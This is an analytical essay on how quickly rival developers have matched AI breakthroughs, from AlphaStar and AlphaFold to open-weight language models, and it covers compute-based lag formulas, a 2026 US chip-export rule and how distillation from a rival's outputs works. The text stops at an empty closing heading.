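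Training OpenAI Five used about 6.7 × 10²² operations, roughly a fifth of GPT-3's total, not counting the computation used to play the games. It lasted ten months because OpenAI kept changing the program. Whenever the team altered the network or the game itself changed, the team moved the trained parameters into the new version instead of starting again. OpenAI later trained the final design from scratch in two months, with a fifth of the first run's compute, and the new network won 98% of its games against the old one. A rival who copied the final design might have saved just as much time and compute.

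No large company seems to have tried to copy OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 system. OpenAI retired it after the public games, and a copy would have earned its owner little. Tencent had the skill to make one. In August 2019, four months after OpenAI's win, Tencent's program beat a team of professionals at Honor of Kings, a similar five-a-side game that the company owns.

DeepMind's AlphaStar attracted imitators. In January 2019 it beat two professional players 5–0 each at StarCraft II, a war game in which players direct up to hundreds of units and see only part of the map. By October a new version was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind published a paper and pseudocode, but not the trained networks.

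StarCraft strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that plays only against itself can lose the ability to beat an old strategy. DeepMind therefore trained a league of 12 agents. Three were main players, one for each of the game's races, three were trained to exploit weaknesses in the main players, and six were trained to exploit weaknesses in the whole league. Each agent trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating this would cost about $3.2 million in rented chips, excluding tuning and testing.

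Data and licences were smaller obstacles. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that AlphaStar reached its top level only when its training started from recordings of human games, but the game's owner, Blizzard, had given researchers recordings and an interface that let programs play.

Teams with little compute fell far short. The agents in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) could compete only with some of the game's built-in opponents. Tencent got much closer with *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source copy of the league method. After eight weeks of training, it lost only one of 12 recorded games against players of Grandmaster rank, the game's highest. But it faced only Zerg opponents, whereas AlphaStar could play as any race against any other. DI-star, an open project linked to the Chinese company SenseTime, also claims Grandmaster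 strength and has released networks for Zerg against Zerg.

In 2023 a Tencent team claimed a superhuman StarCraft agent trained with far less compute than AlphaStar. The claim remains untested because nobody outside DeepMind can play against AlphaStar, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes AlphaStar as the dominant system. Imitators with fewer resources partly succeeded within two years, but by then DeepMind and most of the field had moved on.

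### AlphaFold 2

Protein structure is a better test because drug companies and biologists badly wanted the result. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published.

CASP's main score averages the percentages of amino acids predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom). In the contest whose results came out on 30 November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. The organiser, John Moult, said AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the problem, according to *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*.

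DeepMind outlined the method in a short talk that December and published the paper, code and weights on 15 July 2021. Before that publication, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, the runner-up in the contest, built RoseTTAFold from little more than the outline. Both programs compare a protein with related proteins from other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together probably touch, and each program uses many such clues to work out which parts of the chain are close together.

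Baker's group released the results of its method, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021, six and a half months after the contest. RoseTTAFold was clearly better than earlier methods but did not match AlphaFold 2. Meta researchers later compared the two on newly solved proteins, and RoseTTAFold averaged about 0.82 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, while AlphaFold 2 averaged about 0.88.

OpenFold, led by Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University, fully matched AlphaFold 2. The group wrote the training code that DeepMind had withheld, trained the network from scratch and released it in June 2022. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on exactly half of 90 protein segments from that year's contest.

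OpenFold came out 19 months after the contest, but that delay makes AlphaFold 2 look harder to match than it was. Training didn't need a huge amount of compute, since DeepMind's own run took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. For the last 11 of those months anyone could run DeepMind's program, so most scientists didn't need a copy. OpenFold's users wanted to retrain the network, and companies wanted a version they could use commercially, which DeepMind's licence for the weights did not allow until early 2022. RoseTTAFold is better evidence of how rivals cope when a method is partly secret, because Baker's group got most of the way to matching AlphaFold 2 in half a year.

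### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published on 8 May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, antibodies and drug-like molecules. It places atoms at random and moves them step by step into a plausible structure. The paper described the method in detail but did not include code. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reported that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. An opinion piece, ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, predicted that rebuilding it from the description would be long and expensive "but doable with enough effort".

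The first good rebuild of AlphaFold 3 took four months, arriving in September 2024 when the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. On a standard test, Chai-1 placed 77% of drug-like molecules correctly, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, the same month DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code for non-commercial use. ByteDance produced a third rebuild, Protenix, at about the same time.

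In 2025 a broader test, FoldBench, showed that the three rebuilds still trailed AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 placed 65% of small molecules correctly, and the rebuilds placed between 51% and 55%. On antibodies attached to their targets, AlphaFold 3 was right 48% of the time, Boltz-1 and Protenix about 34%, and Chai-1 about 24%. Antibodies are harder because the parts that grip the target vary so much that related proteins give few clues.

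The rebuilds improved slowly. Science News reported in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that the Columbia group had done its best to replicate AlphaFold 3 with OpenFold3, but that some differences remained. By September 2026 the gap had mostly closed. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) compared AlphaFold 3 and three newer open models on the same inputs. ESMFold2, released in June 2026, matched AlphaFold 3 on antibodies and did slightly better on small molecules, though it got one fewer right than AlphaFold 3 among the 90 small molecules least like anything in the training data. It still trailed on large assemblies of several proteins.

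AlphaFold 3's lead lasted four months or about 25 months, depending on the test, and the longer figure is the better guide to a full match. Licensing helped to keep rivals working on a match, because companies could not use DeepMind's weights commercially. Even in November 2026, Microsoft researchers left AlphaFold 3 out of their comparisons because of its licence (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026, *BioEmu2*).

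### Isomorphic Labs' closed successor

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it says more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest small molecules. The company also claims that IsoDDE predicts how tightly a molecule will bind more accurately than the physics simulations that drug companies treat as the standard. The 27-page technical report gives results but almost no detail about the method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" and added that outsiders knew none of the details.

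Five months later Aureka Research released OpenDDE, an open model built for the same purpose. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that it matches IsoDDE on structure prediction, though they tested mainly antibodies and report a remaining gap on them. Training took about 414,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $830,000 at $2 an hour.

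The next table compares Jang and colleagues' independent results with the figures from Isomorphic's own report, which Clinical Laboratory International reproduces. Each figure is the share of predictions that were acceptably close to the real structure.

| Tester | Model | Antibodies | Small molecules | Small molecules least like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | AlphaFold 3 | 52% | 61% | 29% |
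| Jang and colleagues | Protenix-v1 | 48% | 63% | 21% |
| Jang and colleagues | ESMFold2 | 52% | 64% | 28% |
| Jang and colleagues | OpenDDE | 59% | 55% | 16% |
| Isomorphic Labs | AlphaFold 3 | 48% | 65% | 23% |
| Isomorphic Labs | IsoDDE | 76% | 76% | 50% |

The two testers got different results for AlphaFold 3, so the margins over it are safer to compare than the raw scores. On antibodies, OpenDDE beat AlphaFold 3 by seven points, while Isomorphic claims that IsoDDE beat it by 28. Hua and colleagues report 70% for OpenDDE on this test, which would put it much closer to IsoDDE. Jang and colleagues didn't reproduce that figure with their settings, but they reached 68% by also feeding OpenDDE the internal representations of the other three models.

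No open model comes near IsoDDE's claimed result on unfamiliar small molecules, and none beats AlphaFold 3 there. When Jang and colleagues combined the models in the same way, all three open models improved, but the best result only equalled AlphaFold 3's 29%. Hua and colleagues say they concentrated on proteins and make no claim about small molecules, so OpenDDE's poor result on them doesn't show that an attempt failed. The other open teams, however, have been working on small molecules since 2024.

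Genesis, a commercial rival, may be closer. Genesis (2026) says that its closed model Pearl placed 70% of the molecules in one test to within an ångström when told where they attach to the protein, compared with 27% for the best other single model. The test covered one viral protein and left out IsoDDE. Walters points out in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that Genesis has not disclosed Pearl's artificial training data either.

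Binding strength is harder still to compare. Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026) write in *STORM* that IsoDDE has the highest reported results on several tests, but that nobody can say how much of its advantage comes from its training data, because Isomorphic hasn't disclosed what the data contain. According to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, all of the figures come from the company and none have been independently replicated.

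Researchers disagree about whether private data explain the lead. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that the report followed a long effort to obtain drug companies' unpublished structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped build Boltz-2, doubted that such data mattered much, because his team was still making gains with public data. Pandit and colleagues offer some support for his view with a small model that used only published measurements and no structures. It predicted binding strength at least as well as Boltz-2 on several tests and ran more than 100,000 times faster.

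Ten months after the announcement, nobody has publicly matched all of IsoDDE's claims, though rivals have tried and the open teams have closed part of the gap on antibodies. IsoDDE has probably improved since then, because Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised another $5 billion in November and is still developing the system.

### AlphaProof and its rivals

On 25 July 2024 DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three, and a separate geometry program solved the other.

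AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. It learns much as AlphaZero does, but from whether Lean accepts a proof rather than from the result of a game. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean first, and the system took up to three days on the hardest, whereas students get nine hours for all six.

DeepMind described AlphaProof in a blog post and published the full paper only in November 2025, by which time rivals had caught up. At the July 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points with language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which uses Lean as AlphaProof does, proved four of the six problems during the contest and a fifth afterwards. The start-up Harmonic announced Lean proofs of five problems. In November DeepSeek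 released an open-weight model that it said also reached gold-medal standard.

Rivals therefore took 12 months to match the result, or 16 with an open-weight model. The two years' problems differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but luck is an unlikely explanation because several teams passed the mark at once. They also did so without having the paper. A proof checker gives every team the same reliable reward signal, much like the checkable questions that DeepSeek used to train R1.

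### OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Whether this could happen was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system and includes a Lean version of the proof. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That is about a century of work for one agent, so OpenAI's lead may come as much from compute as from method.

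Two weeks later, NPR reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it. The Clay Institute's rules require publication and then a two-year wait before the prize can be awarded. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

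No rival AI system is known to have matched this by December 2026, but only three months had passed, less time than rivals took to match o1. It is also unclear what would count as a match, since Navier–Stokes has already been solved and a rival would have to solve another problem that experts agree is as hard.

Competitors appear to have been close to the proof. OpenAI began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had settled a related problem. They had actually solved a different one, about a simpler set of fluid equations. Mathematicians told NPR that they had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem solved. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours had also spread about where the proof came from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

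### Why the lags were long

The table gives the first public result, what the developer disclosed, and the lag until December 2026 where nobody has matched it.

| System | Shown | Disclosed | Did rivals try? | First match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | January 2019 | Paper and pseudocode | Yes, with less compute | Zerg only, November 2020; full strength claimed in 2023, untested | 22 months for Zerg only |
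| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | Paper | Not at Dota 2, as far as is known | None | Over 7½ years |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | Talk, then paper, code and weights | Yes | OpenFold, June 2022 | 19 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Paper, then code with restricted weights | Yes | Chai-1 on one test, September 2024; ESMFold2 on most, June 2026 | 4 to 25 months |
| AlphaProof | July 2024 | Blog post, then paper | Yes | Several systems, July 2025 | 12 months |
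| IsoDDE | February 2026 | Results only | Yes | None on all its claims | At least 10 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | Proofs, but not the method | Too early to say | None known | At least 3 months |

Lack of demand best explains the longest lag, OpenAI Five's, and it would not stop rivals from copying a valuable general AI system. OpenAI Five's method was published and several companies could have afforded to copy it, but a copy was worth almost nothing to them. When companies wanted AlphaFold 3 and couldn't license it, the first rebuild appeared within months. Rivals would put far more effort into copying a system that could do most office work than they put into either of these.

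The cost of training kept universities from fully matching AlphaStar. Cost would matter more for general AI, because the training bills are much larger than $3.2 million. It would limit the field to a few rich companies and governments, but wouldn't necessarily slow them.

The need for specialist skill seems to have delayed rivals by months. Baker's laboratory had worked on protein structure for decades and still needed half a year to get most of the way to AlphaFold 2's performance. In general AI, the strongest developers already employ people with the right experience, some hired from one another, so this barrier would be lower among them and higher for other developers.

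Private data may be part of IsoDDE's advantage. Five drug companies have responded by training OpenFold3 on their own structures without showing them to one another, which suggests they expect such data to help. A leading general AI company would also have data that rivals lack, such as records of how customers use its models. This data would probably matter less than private data does in drug design, where many of the useful structures are in company archives, because much of a general model's training data is public text.

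Secrecy about the method is the cause of slow matching most likely to apply to other breakthroughs. IsoDDE and OpenAI's mathematics model are both unmatched, and their developers have kept the methods secret. But rivals caught up with AlphaProof in a year with only a blog post to work from, and they took about as long to pass GPT-4, whose method OpenAI also kept secret. Commercial integer programming solvers have stayed ahead of open ones for much longer, in a market with paying customers, but their developers also have more full-time staff than the open projects.

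These seven systems are a small and lopsided sample. Five come from companies in the Alphabet group and two from OpenAI, and all seven were included because they were famous. Only IsoDDE has kept a large lead over several capable teams that tried to match it, and the evidence for that lead comes from its owner. Even if the seven were a random sample, one such case in seven would be compatible with anywhere from under 1% to 58% of breakthroughs resisting a determined effort to match them.

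## How far behind followers were in late 2026

In late 2026 the best open-weight models scored about as well as the best closed models had scored three to seven months earlier. Most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so this gap also roughly shows how far China trails the United States. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found an average gap of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

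### The measurements side by side

Epoch AI has published several of these estimates and lists them in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both cover GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released that model in June 2026.

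For SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents, which use tools to carry out long jobs such as fixing software (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale.

| Measured by | Period or date | Follower | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight model each day | ECI | 3 |
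| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | ECI | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in several fields | 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Agent tasks | 4.8 |
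| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Agent tasks | 6 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 (93 days) |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 6 (177 days) |

Judging by Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model on the Progress Index, American open-weight developers were about three months behind Chinese ones.

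### Why one model gets several lags

Even for one model, GLM-5.2, estimates of the lag range from 3.4 months to almost seven. The lowest estimate comes from Artificial Analysis's main index. AISI gave the model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also ran it ten times on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

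AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model can also stall either because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. If the problem is keeping a long plan going, followers trail by more on long jobs than short benchmark questions suggest.

The lag varies less consistently with the subject of the test. Epoch AI's hacking lag is longer than its general one, but CAISI found the reverse, with GLM-5.2 six months behind in general and four in hacking. Epoch AI's general lag is also six months if ties don't count, so its two figures may differ mostly because of how they were counted, though timing could also play a part. AISI says two closed models made exceptionally large jumps in hacking in April 2026, after the models GLM-5.2 matched, and it warned that its result doesn't predict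 whether open-weight models will reproduce those jumps.

The measured gap depends more on whether the developer could have seen the questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite small programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had claimed GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's, but CAISI found it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the low PortBench score.

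### Launch-day lags and average lags

A follower's lag grows by a day each day until it releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. AISI and CAISI measure the lag at launch by comparing a model with closed models released before it. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the weeks before a replacement arrives.

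A follower that releases a model every *T* months, each *L* months behind at launch, is *L* + *T*/2 months behind on average. If it launches two months behind and releases every four months, its lag is two months at launch, four on average and six just before the next release. The developer could truthfully claim any of these figures.

Epoch AI recalculates its index scores as new results come in, which makes it harder to compare gaps published at different times. In October 2025 it put the average gap at about seven points, which it said was similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it put the average gap at eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, but the accompanying table showed o3 and GPT-5 less than three points apart. The rise from seven points to eight, or from three months to four, is therefore weak evidence that followers lost ground.

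Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time followers take to catch up halves with each era of language models. They define three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. In the reasoning era, the May 2025 update of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

That trend has only three points, each with its own set of benchmarks, and it depends on which model starts an era. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the analysts' tests. If the agent era begins with GPT-5.2, the catch-up took six months, and the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The analysts also still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 beat it on their benchmarks. Lambert (2026), who develops open models, judged in February in *Open models in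 perpetual catch-up* that the gap was steady at about six months, and he expected it to stay between six and nine.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the rebuilt index

Kimi K3.1 Pro looked close to the frontier in early November. PYMNTS reported that it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark and that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed again. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then two months old, on the Progress Index.

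Within weeks it looked much further behind. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main Intelligence Index so that developers can't train on most of the questions, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores on the new index of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

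Kimi's score was 72% of the leader's on the Intelligence Index and 92% on the Progress Index, where it had 337 points to Fable 5.2's 368. The two scales aren't comparable, so neither percentage means much. Fable 5.2 widened the gap in points on the Progress Index but didn't lengthen the lag in time, because Kimi still matched the score that Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September.

### Turnover among the closed developers

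Developers of closed models overtake one another within weeks. The next table uses Epoch AI's May 2026 scores to show which model led the index over the previous six months.

| Leading model | Developer | Took the lead | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
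| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | Still leading in late May |

The lead changed five times in just over five months, though some of the changes may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by about one point, but the uncertainty range for each model spans about ten points. Anthropic never led on these scores, but Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored only 0.6 points lower.

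GPT-4's lead of almost a year is the longest on the index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Leads have shortened partly because developers release models more often. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic together, Cloutier and colleagues found an average of 213 days between releases in the first era, 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the agent era. A new leader may therefore have moved ahead because its release came next, without copying anything from the old leader.

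The jumps in hacking ability in April 2026 came from two rivals, Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-5.5. CAISI later tested both models with their outer safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview did better at building attacks on a web browser's code (57% to 41%), but GPT-5.5 solved more hacking puzzles (71% to 66%). On this evidence, OpenAI matched a very large step within weeks, though it must have been training GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced its model.

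### Why less compute means a lag of months

A follower with less compute, like the developer in the earlier example with 10 units to the leader's 100, has to wait until the leader's level takes less compute to reach. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level that someone has already reached.

Suppose a leader reaches some level with an amount of compute *C*, the follower has *C*/*k*, and the compute needed for that level falls *c*-fold each year. After *t* years the level needs *C*/*c*ᵗ. The follower gets there when *C*/*c*ᵗ equals *C*/*k*, so *c*ᵗ = *k*, and the lag in years is

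*t* = ln *k* / ln *c*

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*c*) | Lag with 1/3 of the compute | Lag with 1/10 | Lag with 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months | 30 months |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 7 months | 8 months |

The threefold rate is close to the 3.2 that Aschenbrenner used for language models and somewhat above the 2.5 for image classifiers. The rates of six and 60 are only illustrative. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander equated a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, which implies a rate between about three and ten.

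Comparing pairs of models doesn't establish how fast the compute needed for a given score falls. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4's score 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, which implies that the compute needed fell at least 2.8-fold a year. But the May 2025 update of R1 equalled Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with about an eighth of the estimated compute, which would imply a fall of about 4,000-fold a year. The compute needed can't have fallen that fast, so Anthropic probably used far more than the score required.

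With plausible rates, the formula predicts much longer lags than testers measure. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet China's best models are only about six and a half months behind. For both figures to fit the formula, the compute needed to reach a given capability would have to fall about 170-fold a year.

Part of the mismatch comes from leaving out growth. If the follower's own compute grows *g*-fold a year, it has *C* × *g*ᵗ/*k* after *t* years, and the lag becomes

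*t* = ln *k* / ln(*c* × *g*)

With *c* = 3 and *g* = 4, a follower with a tenth of the compute is 11 months behind, and one with a sixteenth is 13 months behind. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also estimated a lag of about 13 months for a 16-fold gap. The match is partly luck, because fourfold growth (*g* = 4) is an assumption.

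Thirteen months is still twice the measured lag, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation from American models. National totals may also be the wrong comparison, because much of a country's compute serves customers or belongs to companies that don't build leading models. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5's training run used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

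The lag depends on the logarithm of *k*, so large changes in compute affect it only modestly. At the rates above, a follower that lost half its compute would fall about three months further behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies the same reasoning to the leader, arguing that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect.

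### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese developers get some of their compute by renting American chips abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that officials will decide case by case.

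ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute developers can use to train the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that the Institute for Progress puts rented chips at nearly a quarter of the total and smuggled chips at another fifth.

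The formula suggests that losing a third of its training compute would immediately put a follower only about two months further behind at the rates above. ChinaTalk's figure of six months is larger because it runs to the end of 2028, by which time Chinese developers would also have lost the chips they expected to add. That figure is how much later China would reach a given amount of compute, and ChinaTalk expects the gap between models to be smaller.

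Its estimate depends mainly on how much rented compute the rule stops. Each additional ten percentage points stopped adds a little over a month, so six months corresponds to stopping about half. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, an exemption that a company like ByteDance could try to stretch. As written, the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the US, though ChinaTalk expects officials to close that gap. Chips could still reach Chinese companies through intermediaries, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

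Developers face very different risks. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot rents its computing power and favours overseas providers. A person familiar with Moonshot said its usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had made distillation harder. A source said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

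### Who estimates nine months

The claim that Chinese models may fall nine months behind comes from Tom's Hardware, which doesn't attribute it to any outside estimator. The article starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It argues that scarcer chips and less distillation could widen the gap to nine months, but gives no calculation.

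The figure is plausible as a forecast. If Moonshot kept launching models two months behind, but once a year instead of every six months, its average lag would rise from five months to eight. The lag of the best Chinese model would rise by less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between. Other forecasts are much larger. Anthropic has said that tighter controls on both chips and distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the company would benefit from such controls.

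A nine-month lag would be worse than before only on tests where the lag had been shorter. On private benchmarks, Chinese models were already eight to ten months behind in mid-2026, before the chip rule existed. On the Progress Index, the best Chinese model was still only 93 days behind on 3 December, two weeks after the rule took effect.

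## Training on a rival's outputs

Some US officials think distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the same report, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagree and call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A follower that relies on distillation can copy only what the leader releases, so the leader could lengthen its lead by releasing less or by guarding its models' outputs better.

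### How a student learns from a teacher

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to write the same ones. The copied model is called the teacher and the new one the student. Training goes through the teacher's text word by word and checks how likely the student thought each word was. If the student gave the teacher's word a probability of *p*, the penalty is

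loss = −ln *p*

A student model that gave the teacher's word a 20% chance gets a penalty of 1.61, and one that gave it 80% gets 0.22. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the average penalty, so the student gradually learns to write what the teacher would have written. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters or training method.

Distillation still requires compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and partly on how much compute the developer has for training.

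The teacher can also grade the student's answers. DeepSeek trained R1 mostly on questions whose answers a program could check, which leaves out most writing, advice and analysis. A strong model can score such work against a list of criteria, and the student's developer can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the student gets each step right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the student's developer has only the final answer, the student must work out the steps itself, which will take about 35 attempts on average. If the developer also has the teacher's chain of thought, the student can learn from an example of every step. If that raised its success on each step to 90%, it would solve the whole problem 35% of the time.

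The example exaggerates the difference, because a teacher model's visible answer often explains some of the steps. But the example shows why closed developers hide the raw reasoning. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

### Why a student rarely passes its teacher

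The penalty is lowest when the student writes exactly what the teacher would, including its mistakes. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, for example, scored below R1 on the 2024 AIME. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a study of small models, found that distillation doesn't always let a student solve problems it couldn't solve before. The researchers suspect that it does only when the teacher supplies new knowledge. They think copying the teacher's style of reasoning makes the student more reliable overall but worse on the hardest questions.

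A student can still beat its teacher if its developer does more than copy the teacher's outputs. If the teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, the developer can check the answers and train only on the three correct ones. The developer can also combine the best answers of several teachers, or continue with reinforcement learning. Stockfish, for example, learned from Leela's evaluations but beat Leela by combining them with a much faster search.

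Waiting for the teacher's release also delays the follower. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it at the start of April. A rival that spends six weeks collecting outputs and two months training will be ready in mid-July, three and a half months after the release but about six months after the leader finished the model. If the leader keeps the model in-house, as OpenAI has done with its mathematics model, rivals can learn only from its published results.

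### What American companies and agencies allege

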